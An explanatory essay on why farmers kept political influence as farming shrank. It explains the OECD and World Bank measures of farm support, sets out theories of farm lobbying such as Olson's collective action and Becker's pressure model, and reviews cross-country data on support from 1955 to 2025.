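# Why farmers kept political power as farming shrank

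## How farming shrank and how support for it is measured

Most people used to work on farms. In today's rich countries a few in a hundred do, and farming brings in one or two percent of national income. Farm policy has not shrunk to match. Their governments still shield farmers from foreign competition, pay them by the hectare and bail them out after bad harvests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, keeps the standard statistics on this support. Its *Overview of agricultural policies and support* (2025) estimates that such policies supplied about 13 percent of farmers' gross receipts in member countries in 2022–24, less than half the share of twenty years earlier. But the OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2026* (2026) puts total support in 56 rich and emerging countries at a record of more than USD 950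 billion in 2025.

Researchers in political economy, the study of how politics determines who gains and who loses, have long asked why farmers kept so much political influence as the group lost most of its members. The answer also bears on the broader claim that a group loses influence once the economy no longer depends on it.

### The long fall

The United States has some of the best records. Around 1800, farming employed about three quarters of the American labour force and produced more than half of the country's output. Two centuries later, it employed 2.5 percent of the labour force and produced under 1 percent of output (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke 2009, *Structural Change out of Agriculture*). More recently, the Arkansas Farm Bureau's *More Than Food* counts about 2.5 million direct farm jobs, less than 2 percent of American employment, and the USDA Economic Research Service's *Ag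 and Food Sectors and the Economy* puts farms at 0.8 percent of GDP in 2023.

Farming's share of workers fell in Europe too. For most of their history, most workers in France, the United Kingdom, Italy and the Netherlands farmed, but fewer than one in ten do now, and in many cases only a few in a hundred, according to *The share of the labor force employed in agriculture has shifted dramatically*, a chart on the data graphics site Voronoi. The decline began more than two hundred years ago in Britain, and came later but faster in Japan and South Korea. About half of Japan's workers were in farming, forestry or fishing at the 1950 census, and about 3 percent are today. South Korea's share fell from over 60 percent in the early 1960s to about 5 percent. Farming now makes up roughly 1 percent of GDP in Japan and less than 2 percent in South Korea and France.

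Our World in Data notes that the estimates for European countries up to 1800 give farming's share of the whole labour force, including unemployed people, while modern series give its share of people in work. This difference hardly matters because farming's share fell from most workers to a few percent.

Economists have two accounts of why workers left farming. In the "labour push" account, better farm technology lets fewer people grow the same food. The share of income spent on food falls as income rises (Engel's law), so the surplus workers have to find other work. In the "labour pull" account, better technology in industry raises wages there and draws people off the land. Both accounts predict fewer farmers and a smaller share of farming in GDP, so we can't use either trend to tell them apart. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke therefore look at prices. If industrial productivity is growing faster,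 manufactured goods get cheaper relative to food; only a strong rise in their relative price points to farm technology improving faster. In the published version of *Structural Change Out of Agriculture*, which covers 12 industrialised countries, Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2011) find that pull dominated until 1920 and push in the later period.

People still needed food as farming shrank, but the economy needed less farm labour. In the push account, this happened because farmers became so good at producing food. Anyone who ties farmers' political influence to their usefulness has to specify whether that means the food they produce or the labour they supply.

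Farm organisations prefer a wider count. The Economic Research Service's figure rises from 0.8 percent to 5.5 percent when it includes food manufacturing, shops, restaurants, textiles, forestry and fishing. The Arkansas Farm Bureau, an interest group, raises its count from under 2 percent of jobs to about 15 percent by adding food manufacturing, wholesaling and retailing, and to about 30 percent by adding suppliers and the spending they all generate. These figures are legitimate for the food system but poor for farmers, since a supermarket cashier gets nothing from a wheat subsidy and pays more for bread when a tariff raises the price of flour.

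### What support consists of, and who pays

Tariffs tax imports, and quotas cap their quantity. Many countries combine the two in a tariff-rate quota, with a low tariff up to a set quantity and a high one beyond it. All of these raise the domestic price above the world price, so shoppers pay more for home-grown food as well as imports. The extra money goes to farmers when the food is home-grown and to the treasury as tariff revenue when it is imported, though under a plain quota the money from imports often goes to whoever holds the import licence. The OECD estimates that in 2022–24 consumers in OECD countries transferred USD 77 billion a year to farmers in this way and another USD 22 billion, essentially tariff revenue, to the state. Hardly any of the USD 77 billion appears in a government budget, so finance ministers don't have to fund it each year.

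A guaranteed price works through the same gap. The government promises a minimum price and buys up crops when the market price falls below it. Consumers pay the higher price, and taxpayers pay for what the state buys and stores. In South Korea, where people eat less rice than they used to, the government has repeatedly bought surplus rice and spent heavily on storing and moving it, according to the OECD's *Agriculture and primary sectors*, a chapter on savings in public budgets.

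The other forms come out of taxes:

- Input subsidies make fertiliser, fuel, seed or farm buildings cheaper. They are a leaky way to help farmers. Research that the OECD cites from 2001 put the part that ends up as extra farm income at only 25 percent, since some of the benefit goes to the companies that sell the inputs.
- Payments per hectare or per animal go to people who are farming now, in proportion to the land they work or the stock they keep.
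- Decoupled payments depend on something fixed, such as the area a farm had in some past year, and the recipient need not grow anything to receive them. England has taken this to its limit while winding its old payments down: recipients keep getting the shrinking sums until 2027 even if they leave farming.
- Insurance support usually means that the state pays part of the premium on a policy against bad weather or low prices. Disaster aid after the event does a similar job without a contract, and it accounts for a significant part of the recent increase in OECD countries.

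Between 2022 and 2024, price support made up 23 percent of all farm support in OECD countries, and budget payments to farmers made up 40 percent. The rest went to general services such as research, inspection and infrastructure, and to food aid for consumers, almost all of it in the United States.

### Three measures of support

The OECD's main measure of farm support is the Producer Support Estimate (PSE), the yearly total of transfers from consumers and taxpayers to individual farmers that arise from farm policy, whatever the policy's purpose. It is the sum of market price support and budget payments. Market price support is the gap between the domestic price and the world price, multiplied by the quantity produced, and it is negative where policy holds domestic prices down. To compare countries, the OECD uses the %PSE, which is the PSE as a percentage of gross farm receipts (the value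 of farm output at domestic prices plus budget payments).

Suppose a country's farmers grow 10 tonnes of grain, and a tariff lets them sell it at 150 a tonne when the world price is 100. The government also pays them 200 from the budget. Market price support is the price gap of 50 times 10 tonnes, or 500, so total support is 700. Gross farm receipts are 1,500 from sales plus the 200 payment, or 1,700. The %PSE is total support divided by gross farm receipts, which is 700/1,700, or 41 percent.

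World Bank researchers built a second measure, the nominal rate of assistance (NRA), in a database that covers 82 countries and goes back to 1955. Anderson, Rausser and Swinnen (2013), in *Political Economy of Public Policies*, describe it as the percentage by which policy raises farmers' gross returns above what they would have been without it. The grain would have fetched 1,000 at the world price, so the NRA is 700/1,000, or 70 percent. The support is 700 in both measures, but the PSE's denominator includes that support, so the %PSE is smaller and cannot pass 100 percent, while the NRA has no ceiling. Where policy makes the domestic price five times the world price, the %PSE is 80 and the NRA is 400 percent.

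The database also leaves decoupled payments out of the NRA when it compares farming with other sectors, because in principle they do not change what anyone produces. If the 200 in the example were decoupled, the NRA in that comparison would be 50 percent, and the %PSE would still be 41.

Both measures move when world prices move, even if no law changes. Here are the same ten tonnes, the same domestic price of 150 and the same payment of 200 at three world prices:

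| World price | Market price support | Total support | %PSE | NRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 700 | 900 | 53% | 113% |
| 100 | 500 | 700 | 41% | 70% |
| 150 | 0 | 200 | 12% | 13% |

In the bottom row, the world price has caught up with the domestic one, but farmers have lost no political battle. The tariff may still be in law and could protect them again when world prices fall. The OECD gives the same warning about its own figures. A fall in the %PSE is weak evidence that farmers have lost influence unless one also knows what happened to world prices and to the rules.

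The third measure compares farming with everything else. A country can leave farm prices alone and still hurt its farmers by protecting its factories, because protected factories bid up wages and make the things farmers buy dearer. The relative rate of assistance (RRA) picks this up. It uses the NRA for the tradable part of farming and the NRA for other tradable goods:

RRA = 100 × [(100 + NRA farm) / (100 + NRA non-farm) − 1]

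The RRA is zero when policy assists farming and other sectors equally. If policy assists farming by 70 percent and other sectors by 10 percent, the RRA is 100 × (170/110 − 1), or about 55 percent. If farming gets nothing and industry gets 30 percent, it is about −23 percent, even if farmers are not taxed directly. The RRA is probably the most politically informative of the three measures because it shows whom a government favours, but it needs data on industrial protection that the OECD's series do not supply.

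All three measure transfers, but political influence can also win farmers other benefits. If a government exempts farms from a pollution rule, farmers gain but the PSE does not change.

### Support per sector, support per farmer

The OECD finds that total support for farming in its member countries fell markedly as a share of GDP over the past twenty years, to 0.53 percent in 2024, and attributes most of the fall to farming becoming a smaller part of the economy. This share measures the burden on the country, and it can fall even if each remaining farmer gets more than before.

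In the grain example, if ten farmers grow the ten tonnes, each gets 70 in support. If machines let two farmers grow the same crop, each gets 350. The %PSE is 41 percent in both cases, and if the rest of the economy has grown in the meantime, farm support has fallen as a share of GDP. The same history can therefore look like decline, stability or a fivefold gain, depending on the measure. The share of GDP is the one to use for judging whether farm policy is a heavy cost. Support per farmer is a better measure of how well farmers have done out of politics, though, as an average, it doesn't show how unevenly the money is distributed.

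### What "power" means here

Writers on farm politics use "power" to mean at least three things, one of which is winning transfers. The producer support estimate (PSE) and the nominal rate of assistance (NRA) measure transfers reasonably well. But a transfer doesn't prove that farmers have power. A government may pay them after a drought because voters want it to or because it fears for the food supply, without any farmer lobbying for it.

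Farmers may also block reform. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the European Union appeared willing to let a round of world trade talks collapse over farm policy, with every other sector's trade at stake. This kind of power is harder to measure, because the figures don't include cuts that ministers never proposed for fear of a fight.

Farmers may also hold a larger share of public offices than of jobs. If 8 percent of a parliament's members farm in a country where 2 percent of workers do, farmers' share of seats is four times their share of the workforce. Holding these seats doesn't necessarily bring farmers any money, and they can benefit greatly from a parliament with very few farmers in it.

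### The puzzle

Anderson and colleagues estimate that farm and food policies accounted for 70 percent of the worldwide welfare cost of all distortions to trade in goods in 2004, when farming made up 6 percent of world trade and 3 percent of world GDP. Old privileges that were never abolished don't fully explain this, because many poor countries have taxed farmers more heavily than other producers, while rich countries have subsidised them. Economists call this pattern the development paradox, since one would expect farmers to get more support where they are more numerous.

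Several explanations have been proposed for why farmers kept political power as farming shrank. Small groups organise more easily than large ones, and a few farmers who each gain a lot will lobby harder than millions of shoppers who each lose a little. As farmers become fewer and everybody else richer, generous help for each farmer costs everybody else less, so fewer people object. Farmers whose incomes lag behind those in the towns have more reason to press for help. Electoral systems often give rural districts more seats per voter. Existing programmes have defenders, such as people who bought land at a price that included the value of the subsidy and don't want to lose what they paid for. Farm-state legislators trade votes with colleagues who want other things, such as food aid for the poor. And much of the public likes farmers and is willing to pay to support them.

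These arguments can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. The arguments from small numbers and low cost imply that support per farmer should rise as farming shrinks. The argument from existing programmes implies only that support should last where it already exists, and does not explain how it began. If influence followed the economy's need for farm labour, support per farmer should have fallen.

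## Why a shrinking group can gain influence

In *Space, Agriculture, and Organization*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1985) tried to explain the development paradox, which runs against the expectation that a group loses influence as it shrinks. A group that loses nine tenths of its voters ought to lose influence in a democracy, and probably some under a dictator too, since a large group can make more trouble than a small one. Olson's explanation was that farmers in rich countries can form lobbies, which farmers in poor countries usually can't do.

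### Free riders

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people who share an interest do not necessarily act together to pursue it. A tariff on imported wheat, for example, raises the price for every wheat grower, including those who gave nothing to the campaign for it. In a large group, one grower's contribution makes almost no difference to whether the campaign succeeds, so a grower who thinks only of his own income keeps his money and hopes the others will pay. If the others reason the same way, nobody campaigns, even though they would all be better off with the tariff. Economists call this free riding, and the difficulty it creates is the collective action problem.

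Suppose the tariff would bring each grower 2,000 and the campaign costs 100 per grower, with each contribution adding equally to the chance of success. If there are ten growers, one who pays his 100 raises the chance by a tenth, which is worth 200 to him, so he pays. If there are a million growers, his contribution is worth only 0.002 to him. He would break even with 20 growers.

Olson thought that even small groups usually spend less than would be best for the group, and that their biggest members tend to pay a disproportionate share of the cost. This is because a grower with half the land gets half the benefit, and may find it worthwhile to pay for the whole campaign alone.

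To organise, a large group needs either compulsion, as when a union makes membership a condition of the job, or a selective incentive, which is a private benefit reserved for members. Olson's main farming example was the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest general farm organisation in the United States. It grew up around the extension service, a government scheme that from 1914 helped to pay for agricultural advisers in farm counties. In many places the adviser worked through a local farm bureau, and farmers joined the bureau to get his help. Later the state farm bureaus set up cooperatives and insurance companies that served their members. By 1985 Olson attributed most of the membership of the major American farm organisations to arrangements in which cooperatives deducted dues from the dividends they owed farmers, or insurers added dues to premiums.

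Lobbying is then a by-product of selling something else. A farmer can join for the insurance without having any view on wheat prices, and the organisation's lobbyists still count him when they tell Congress how many farmers they represent. Membership figures are therefore poor evidence of what farmers want. But people also join organisations out of loyalty, duty or shared belief, as Anderson and colleagues point out. Olson thought such motives rarely mattered where money was at stake. If they matter much among farmers, free riding is a milder problem than the arithmetic suggests, and a farm lobby could survive without selling insurance.

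### Farms, distance and the state

Olson's 1985 paper attributes farmers' gain in influence to the space farming takes up, not to their falling numbers, although his work can easily be read as saying that small groups beat large ones.

A factory can put thousands of workers on a few acres, but much crop farming may have only one worker per square mile, so a manager with ten workers would have ten square miles to watch. Soil and weather differ from field to field, so decisions have to be made on the spot, and hired hands have little reason to make them well. Rich American families learned this in the nineteenth century, when their huge "bonanza farms", started on land the government had granted to railways, lost out to homesteaders, many of them immigrants. Farms stayed small, and tens or hundreds of thousands of them grow each major crop.

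Distance also stops farmers from fixing prices on their own. Strikers can watch a factory gate, but farmers who agree to hold back grain would have to watch every road in the country to catch those who sell. The National Farmers' Organization, an American group, tried this with pickets and failed each time. So farmers who want higher prices have to get them from the government.

Most farmers in poor countries cannot lobby because roads are bad, many of them can't read, and coups and repression break up the organisations they do form. Manufacturers are few and live near each other in the cities, so they can organise more easily and get tariffs, while farmers get low prices. Olson made an exception for places where a few families own most of the land, such as nineteenth-century Prussia, because those landowners are also a small group. Once transport, schooling and political stability improve,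 ordinary farmers can organise too, and they begin to seek subsidies.

On this account, the fall in farm numbers doesn't itself increase farmers' influence, and the free-rider arithmetic suggests that it couldn't do much. If the number of growers drops from ten million to one million, the expected return on a grower's 100 rises from 0.0002 to 0.002, which still gives him no reason to pay. Anderson and colleagues report the same objection from other researchers: even rich countries have very many farmers, and their interests don't always match. The United States still has around 2.5 million farm jobs.

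Farmers' interests can clash, since cattle farmers buy the grain that wheat farmers sell. In England, Germany and France at the end of the nineteenth century, big grain growers wanted tariffs, and small farmers, many of whom kept livestock, opposed them. Theorists disagree about whether inequality among farmers helps or hinders a lobby. A few large landowners can organise easily and may pay the lobby's costs for everyone. But large and small farmers often want different things, and free riding may be more common in a mixed group. Both arguments are probably right, with inequality helping a lobby only while its large and small members want the same policy.

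Farmers also have allies who are much easier to organise. Food processors and farm suppliers are few and well financed, and their share of jobs and national income falls much more slowly than farming's (Swinnen 2009, *Political Economy of Agricultural Distortions*). In Europe, farm protection grew alongside cooperative food companies. The organisation argument holds if these allies are counted, but then part of the farm lobby's strength belongs to dairies and sugar refiners.

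### The bill for everybody else

A rival explanation does not depend on lobbying. Suppose a government gives each farmer 1,000 and collects the money equally from everyone else. If farmers are a share *f* of the population, each non-farmer pays 1,000 × *f* / (1 − *f*).

| Farmers per 100 people | Total bill | Cost to each non-farmer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 250 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 111 |
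| 3 | 3,000 | 31 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 |

When half the country farms, each non-farmer pays as much as each farmer receives. When 3 percent farm, about 32 non-farmers share the cost of supporting each farmer.

In 1983 the Chicago economist Gary Becker published a general theory of how groups compete for political influence. In his model, one group receives a subsidy and another pays the tax that funds it. Both spend money and effort on political pressure, and the size of the subsidy depends on how much pressure each produces. Each group spends until one more unit of pressure would cost as much as it brings in. The outcome depends partly on how well each group controls free riding. Badly organised farmers can therefore still win if taxpayers are even worse organised.

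The balance also depends on deadweight cost, which is the value that a tax or subsidy destroys because people change what they buy, grow or work at. If taxpayers lose 1,200 for every 1,000 that farmers gain, they have more reason to oppose the subsidy than farmers have to lobby for it. A common textbook approximation is that this waste grows with the square of the tax. If taking 1,000 from a person wastes 200, taking 31 wastes only about 0.2. Paying one farmer 1,000 then wastes 200 when farmers are half the population and each taxpayer pays 1,000, but about 6 when farmers are 3 percent and each taxpayer pays about 31. The waste in practice depends on how strongly growers and buyers react to prices. *Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium* treats this as the "consequences" side of Becker's model, next to a "causes" side that covers lobbying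 and free riding.

In Becker's model, groups compete through pressure of any kind. In a 1992 article on farm research and subsidies, Harry de Gorter, David Nielson and Gordon Rausser modelled politicians who need support. Johan Swinnen did the same in a 1994 article, an early version of which is *A Positive Theory Of Agricultural Protection* (1991). The obvious objection to these models is that a shrinking group also loses votes. Anderson and colleagues accept this but say that, under plausible assumptions, the fall in opposition outweighs the lost votes.

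The argument works only if people's anger rises faster than the amount they lose. In a country of 100 people, a politician gives each farmer 1,000 and takes the money equally from everyone else. With 50 farmers, each of the other 50 people loses 1,000. With 3 farmers, each of the other 97 loses about 31. If anger rose in exact proportion to the loss, the number of farmers wouldn't affect the size of the payment, because the total taken always equals the total given. If anger rises faster than the loss, 97 people who lose 31 each are less angry in total than 3 people who lose 1,000 each. That seems right for most people, who don't change their vote over 31, but it is a claim about voters that the arithmetic alone doesn't establish.

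Swinnen also emphasized the gap between farm and city incomes, since politicians can win more support by giving money to people who have fallen behind. Suppose that farmers earn 10,000 less than everybody else, that moving money wastes nothing, and that an extra unit of income always wins more support from a poorer voter than from a richer one. A politician who wants the most support will then move money until incomes are equal. When farmers are 50 percent of the population, each farmer receives 5,000 and each non-farmer pays 5,000. When they are 3 percent, each farmer receives 9,700 and each non-farmer pays 300. The payment per farmer has nearly doubled, while the total bill has fallen by almost nine tenths. The example therefore fits both trends in farm support, a smaller burden on the country and more money for each farmer.

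It also shows why the process can't continue forever. However few farmers remain, none of them gets more than the gap of 10,000, and the payment disappears if farm incomes catch up. Influence also becomes harder to maintain when there are very few farmers, because a lobby has to pay for an office and staff out of fewer subscriptions, and at some point no legislator has enough farmers in his district to worry about. So influence should rise as farmers become fewer and then fall, but the models don't locate the turning point, and a country at 2 percent could be on either side of it.

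Being a small group doesn't explain why farmers in particular get support. Florists and librarians are also small groups, and paying each of them 1,000 would cost other people very little, yet governments don't do it. The income gap is one explanation. Swinnen gives another, drawn from work by Richard Baldwin and Frédéric Robert-Nicoud, that declining industries gain more from lobbying than growing ones. If florists won a subsidy, new florists would open and compete the gain away. In a declining industry, owners have already sunk money into buildings and equipment, and support can raise their profits considerably before newcomers find it worth entering. Both explanations make decline itself part of the reason for support, so a small group that is thriving would probably get none.

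### Food bills and voters who don't look

Most farm support once came through higher food prices, which matter less to richer households. Suppose a tariff raises food prices by 20 percent. If families can't switch to cheaper food, one that spends half its income on food loses about 10 percent of its income, while one that spends a tenth loses about 2 percent. Where food is a large part of spending, employers also object because workers demand higher wages when food becomes more expensive. Factory owners and their workers have therefore often opposed farm tariffs together, but both lose interest as food takes a smaller share of wages. Because this effect comes from rising incomes, it would weaken the opposition even in a country where the farm population had stopped shrinking.

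In 1957 the political economist Anthony Downs added another reason why people may not object to losses they would dislike. Finding out about a policy takes time, and one voter can hardly change the result, so it is rational to stay ignorant of a policy when the loss is too small to justify the effort of learning about it. A non-farmer who loses 31 a year would need at least an evening to work out how sugar quotas or milk prices cause the loss. A farmer with 1,000 at stake has more reason to find out, and hears much of it through his work anyway. Anderson and colleagues conclude that governments will tend towards policies with concentrated benefits and scattered costs.

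The Public Affairs Council's *How Small Lobby Groups Defeat Larger Rivals* describes a more recent version of this argument by the game theorist David Levine, who also uses farm subsidies as his example. He argues that hardly anyone will spend a day lobbying to save a few dollars, but many would do it for a few hundred thousand. In *Size, fungibility, and the strength of lobbying organizations*, the smaller group wins when the prize is money, but the larger group wins when the prize is something everyone can enjoy at once, such as civil rights. Farmers who do well out of subsidies may therefore have no special advantage in other disputes.

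Rational ignorance explains why voters don't object to farm support better than it explains why they would approve of it. Voters who know nothing about farm policy can't be grateful for it, and a newspaper can easily inform them by printing a list of who received the largest payments. If ignorance protects farm support, we would expect governments to prefer tariffs and price guarantees, whose cost is hidden in shop prices, to payments that appear in the budget. We would also expect farm support to weaken once it becomes visible.

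### Programmes with defenders

In the models so far, a politician sets the level of farm support that suits him, based only on the current farm population and food budget. Institutional lock-in adds the idea that past decisions shape present ones.

A farm programme needs an agency to run it, and the agency's staff have careers that depend on it. A committee of legislators writes its rules, and members from farm districts have the most reason to want a seat there. The farmers who receive the money, the banks that lent to them, and the landowners who paid more for their land because of the subsidy become the programme's clients. Olson cites the sociologist Max Weber for the simplest case, an organisation that continues after losing its purpose because some official makes a living from it.

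Legislative rules help farmers keep the programmes they already have. Suppose that cutting a programme requires the agreement of two chambers and a president, and that each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing. The cut passes only one time in eight, so the programme usually survives even if nobody is especially fond of it. The programme would have faced the same odds when it was new, so the rules favour what already exists, whoever benefits. They can also work against farmers. A law that lapses unless legislators renew it puts the burden on its defenders, and a payment fixed in money loses value as prices rise.

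Farmers may also choose forms of support that keep up their numbers. *Inefficient Redistribution*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, considers the case where a group's future transfers depend on its size. Farmers would then prefer price supports to more efficient kinds of help, because high prices discourage people from leaving farming and attract new farmers. This is nearly the opposite of the cost-per-opponent argument, in which a farmer benefits, rather than losing an ally, when his neighbour sells up and moves to town. The two effects can't both be the main force, although farm organisations might believe they need numbers even if they don't.

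Lock-in doesn't explain well how farm support begins. According to Olson, Korea and Taiwan held farm prices below world levels before they industrialised in the 1960s, but protected farmers heavily by the mid-1980s, so their farmers can't have been defending an old subsidy. Olson's own version of lock-in, in which long-stable societies accumulate lobbies, is also hard to reconcile with Japan. He argued that totalitarian government and then the Allied occupation had removed or transformed most Japanese interest groups, yet in 1985 he listed Japan among the countries where farm subsidies were most striking. Either the farm lobby formed again very quickly or support didn't depend on a long accumulation of lobbies.

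### How to tell the explanations apart

The most common evidence is that countries with fewer farmers protect them more, but this does little to show why. Smaller groups may organise better, and supporting fewer farmers costs less. Both explanations predict the same pattern, which Swinnen calls "observational equivalence". Falling food budgets predict it too, because countries with fewer farmers are also richer, and richer households spend a smaller share of their income on food. The explanations can be distinguished only by their other predictions.

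| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Better organisation | Support follows roads, schooling and stable government; a lobby shrinks if it loses its members-only benefits | Generous support where farmers are poorly organised |
| Low cost per opponent | Support per farmer rises as the farm share falls, down to some low level | Support per farmer falls along with the farm share while other conditions stay the same |
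| Income gap | Support grows when farm incomes lag and shrinks when they catch up | Lasting support for farmers who earn more than other people |
| Small food budgets | Protection rises with income even where the farm share is steady | No difference between households that spend a lot on food and those that spend little |
| Rational ignorance | Hidden support outlasts visible support | Voters know what farm payments cost and still back them |
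| Lock-in | Support outlives its reasons, and similar countries differ because they started differently | Support appears from nothing, or ends quickly under unchanged rules |

Some of these tests are hard to run because governments change several things at once, and roads, incomes and farm numbers change together over decades. Comparing motives within one legislature is easier. In *Why Do Members of Congress Support Agricultural Protection?*, Bellemare and Carnes (2013) used votes in the US Congress from 1999 to 2009 to compare the influence of lobbying, legislators' own preferences and electoral incentives. Their findings point to electoral incentives. This weakens the case for organisation as the main cause in the United States, though a lobby may still matter by telling legislators how farmers will vote.

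The cost-per-opponent and food-budget arguments imply that assistance to farmers should have kept rising relative to other sectors as incomes rose and farming shrank. Anderson and colleagues find that it did until the mid-1980s, but then fell in some rich countries, most of all in the European Union. They suggest that world trade rules limited protection, that commercial television and newspapers made voters better informed, and that the European Union exposed the cost of its policy when it replaced high prices with payments from its budget. If they are right about the payments and the press, the decline fits Downs's argument better than Olson's, because farmers had not become any worse at organising. But the decline could also reflect a turning point at very low farm numbers or a narrower income gap.

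## What statistics across countries show, 1955 to 2025

The World Bank database behind the NRA and the RRA uses one measure of support for poor and rich countries over several decades, so it can be used to test whether support rises as farming shrinks. It covers 82 countries, from Ethiopia and Zimbabwe to Norway, that together hold at least nine tenths of the world's people. The records run up to 2010 and average 45 years per country.

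The estimates come from comparing domestic with world prices for about eleven products per country, which make up some 70 percent of the value of farm output. For the other 30 percent, they rely on what Anderson and colleagues call a "guesstimate". A gap of five points between two countries therefore means little. But in parts of East Asia the figures moved by more than a hundred points, far more than errors in the guesstimates are likely to produce.

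### From taxing farmers to protecting them

The development paradox is clearest in Asia. These are RRAs in percent, averaged over each decade:

| Economy | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | −13 | 42 | 126 | 180 | 148 |
| Taiwan | −4 | 3 | 20 | 47 | 63 |
| Philippines | −10 | −20 | −5 | 16 | 10 |
| China | no data | no data | −54 | −17 | 2 |
| India | −51 | −41 | −11 | −13 | 0 |
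| Pakistan | −63 | −47 | −37 | −29 | −13 |

In the 1980s, Chinese policy kept farmers' returns relative to other producers' at less than half of what they would have been under equal treatment. In the 1990s, Korean policy raised Korean farmers' relative returns to 2.8 times what they would have been under equal treatment.

Changes within Korea over time are better evidence than a comparison of Korea with Ethiopia, because Korea's land and climate stayed the same while its support for farmers changed. But Korea was also getting rich, so its history fits nearly every explanation of why farmers kept political power as farming shrank.

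The RRA also rises when a government stops protecting its factories, so a rise doesn't have to mean that farmers won anything. Across developing countries, Anderson and colleagues find, cuts in industrial protection contributed as much to the rise as cuts in the burden on farming. In China, a system of two exchange rates worked as a tax on trade and accounted for almost a fifth of the bias against farmers in the 1980s. The government had abolished it by the mid-1990s, and farmers could gain from that without any lobbying.

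But reforms of this kind can only bring the RRA back to zero. Once factories get no protection, the RRA equals the NRA for farming, and only help for farmers can push it higher. Korea's RRA rose above zero in the early 1970s, and the average for developing countries did so after the early 1990s, so industrial reform alone cannot explain either rise.

Australia and New Zealand are hard to explain if a small farm population is enough to give farmers political power. Both were rich and had few farmers, yet for most of the twentieth century their policies favoured factories over farms, because tariffs on manufactured goods far exceeded farm support. Both countries are also large exporters of food. An import tariff does little for a sheep farmer who sells most of his wool and meat abroad, so politicians there could not use the easiest way to help farmers.

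### Europe's fall

Until 2004, the European Union was the only part of the rich world where the RRA fell significantly. The EU's RRA averaged 77 percent in the 1980s and 11 percent in 2005–10, while the rate in the rest of Western Europe hardly changed. Farmers were also a small minority in Switzerland and Norway, and world trade rules bound those countries too, so neither fact alone can explain why support fell so much further in the EU.

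The drop from 77 to 11 exaggerates what European farmers lost. The RRA leaves out decoupled payments, and the Union had moved much of its support into them. World food prices also rose steeply in 2005–10, which narrowed the gap that tariffs create between European and world prices. By the OECD's measure, which counts decoupled payments, support for producers in the Union was 16.4 percent of gross farm receipts in 2022–24, according to *Government support for Canadian farmers has plummeted* (Farms.com, 2025). That is about 20 percent on the NRA's scale. *UK farmers receive less support than EU counterparts, OECD finds* (FarmingUK, 2026) gives 17.4 percent of receipts for 2023–25.

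### The OECD's record since 1986

For OECD countries as a group, the %PSE was 35 percent in 1986–88, 28 percent in 2000–02, 18 percent in 2010–12 and 13 percent in 2022–24. This looks like a long defeat for farmers. The OECD's dollar figures, here in rounded billions per year, make it less clear:

| | 1986–88 | 2000–02 | 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of farm production | 596 | 674 | 1,529 |
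| Support to producers | 230 | 217 | 220 |
| – through prices | 174 | 125 | 80 |
| – through budget payments | 56 | 93 | 140 |
| %PSE | 35 | 28 | 13 |

Farmers received almost as many dollars of support in 2022–24 as in 1986–88, but the value of production grew about two and a half times, so support became a much smaller share of receipts. The %PSE, which measures that share, can therefore fall because output or its price rises, even if no farmer loses a payment.

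Consumer prices in the United States have more than doubled since the late 1980s, so the real value of total support has fallen by more than half. But the number of farmers has fallen too. If it fell by the same proportion, each remaining farmer got about as much as before. Whether that happened can't be determined from the OECD's totals, and it matters most for the explanations that predict rising support per farmer.

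The composition of support also changed. Budget payments rose from about 9 percent of the value of production in 1986–88 to 14 percent in 2000–02, then fell back to 9 percent in 2022–24. Price support fell from 29 percent to 5 percent between 1986–88 and 2022–24. It therefore accounts for the entire decline, and it is the part that moves with world prices.

Measured assistance to farmers can change a lot when world prices move, because governments try to shield their own farmers and shoppers from the swings. Anderson and colleagues find that barely half of a change in a world price reaches domestic markets within a year. Measured assistance fell when world prices jumped in 1974 and 2008, and rose when they slumped in 1986. The OECD's series begins in 1986, near a peak, so the later decline looks larger than it would in a series that began in 1974.

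Policy still caused some of the decline. In the 1980s, support made up 70 to 80 percent of what farmers covered by the OECD's database received for rice, milk and sugar, and the OECD credits trade negotiations and reforms with bringing this down. Farmers' prices in OECD countries, including payments per tonne, averaged 46 percent above world prices in 1986–88 and 6 percent above them in 2022–24. A price swing alone could hardly have narrowed the gap that much and kept it narrow for years.

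The most recent years are harder to interpret. The %PSE rose from 12.1 percent in 2022 to 14.0 percent in 2024, and support to producers grew by USD 31 billion, of which USD 30 billion was price support. Grain prices soared in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, then fell. Much of the rise in support may therefore have happened without any change in the law.

### The rise in 2025

The OECD reported in November 2026 that the long decline in agricultural support relative to production had reversed. It publishes several totals for the same countries, so what reversed depends on which total it was using.

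In 2022–24, governments in the 54 countries that the OECD then covered provided USD 842 billion a year in positive support, of which USD 624 billion went to individual farmers, USD 112 billion to general services and USD 105 billion to consumers. Some governments, above all India's and Argentina's, also held farm prices below world prices, which cost farmers USD 179 billion a year. After subtracting this, net total support was USD 663 billion and net support to producers was USD 445 billion. All four support figures are correct, but they differ depending on whether they include services and consumers and whether they subtract farmers' losses from low prices.

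Total positive support for agriculture reached a record of more than USD 950 billion in 2025, which is USD 121 billion, or nearly 15 percent, more than in 2023. It rose from 17.6 percent of the value of farm production in 2023 to 19.1 percent in 2025, according to Libnanews' *Agricultural Support* (2026) and Milliyet's *Küresel tarım destekleri geçen yıl 950 milyar doları aşarak rekor kırdı* (2026). These percentages are not comparable with the %PSE of 13 percent for OECD countries because they include services and consumer aid, leave out the losses of farmers whose governments hold prices down, and cover China.

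The two shares imply that the value of production grew by about 6 percent while support grew by nearly 15. Had support only kept pace with production, it would have been about USD 75 billion lower in 2025. That is a real change of direction, but a small one so far. The OECD's earlier figures put the average share at 20 percent in 2010–19, so the record in dollars is still below the previous decade's average as a share of production. (The 2026 report adds Egypt and Peru, which makes the comparison slightly rough.)

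In emerging economies, most of the increase came from measures that raise prices. In OECD countries it came mainly from budget payments to farmers, including disaster aid. A fall in world prices can't produce a budget payment by itself, because someone has to approve the payment or an existing programme has to trigger it. The rise in OECD countries is therefore better evidence about politics than the rise of 2022–24 was. It still doesn't prove lobbying, and a few years of bad weather could raise the share temporarily.

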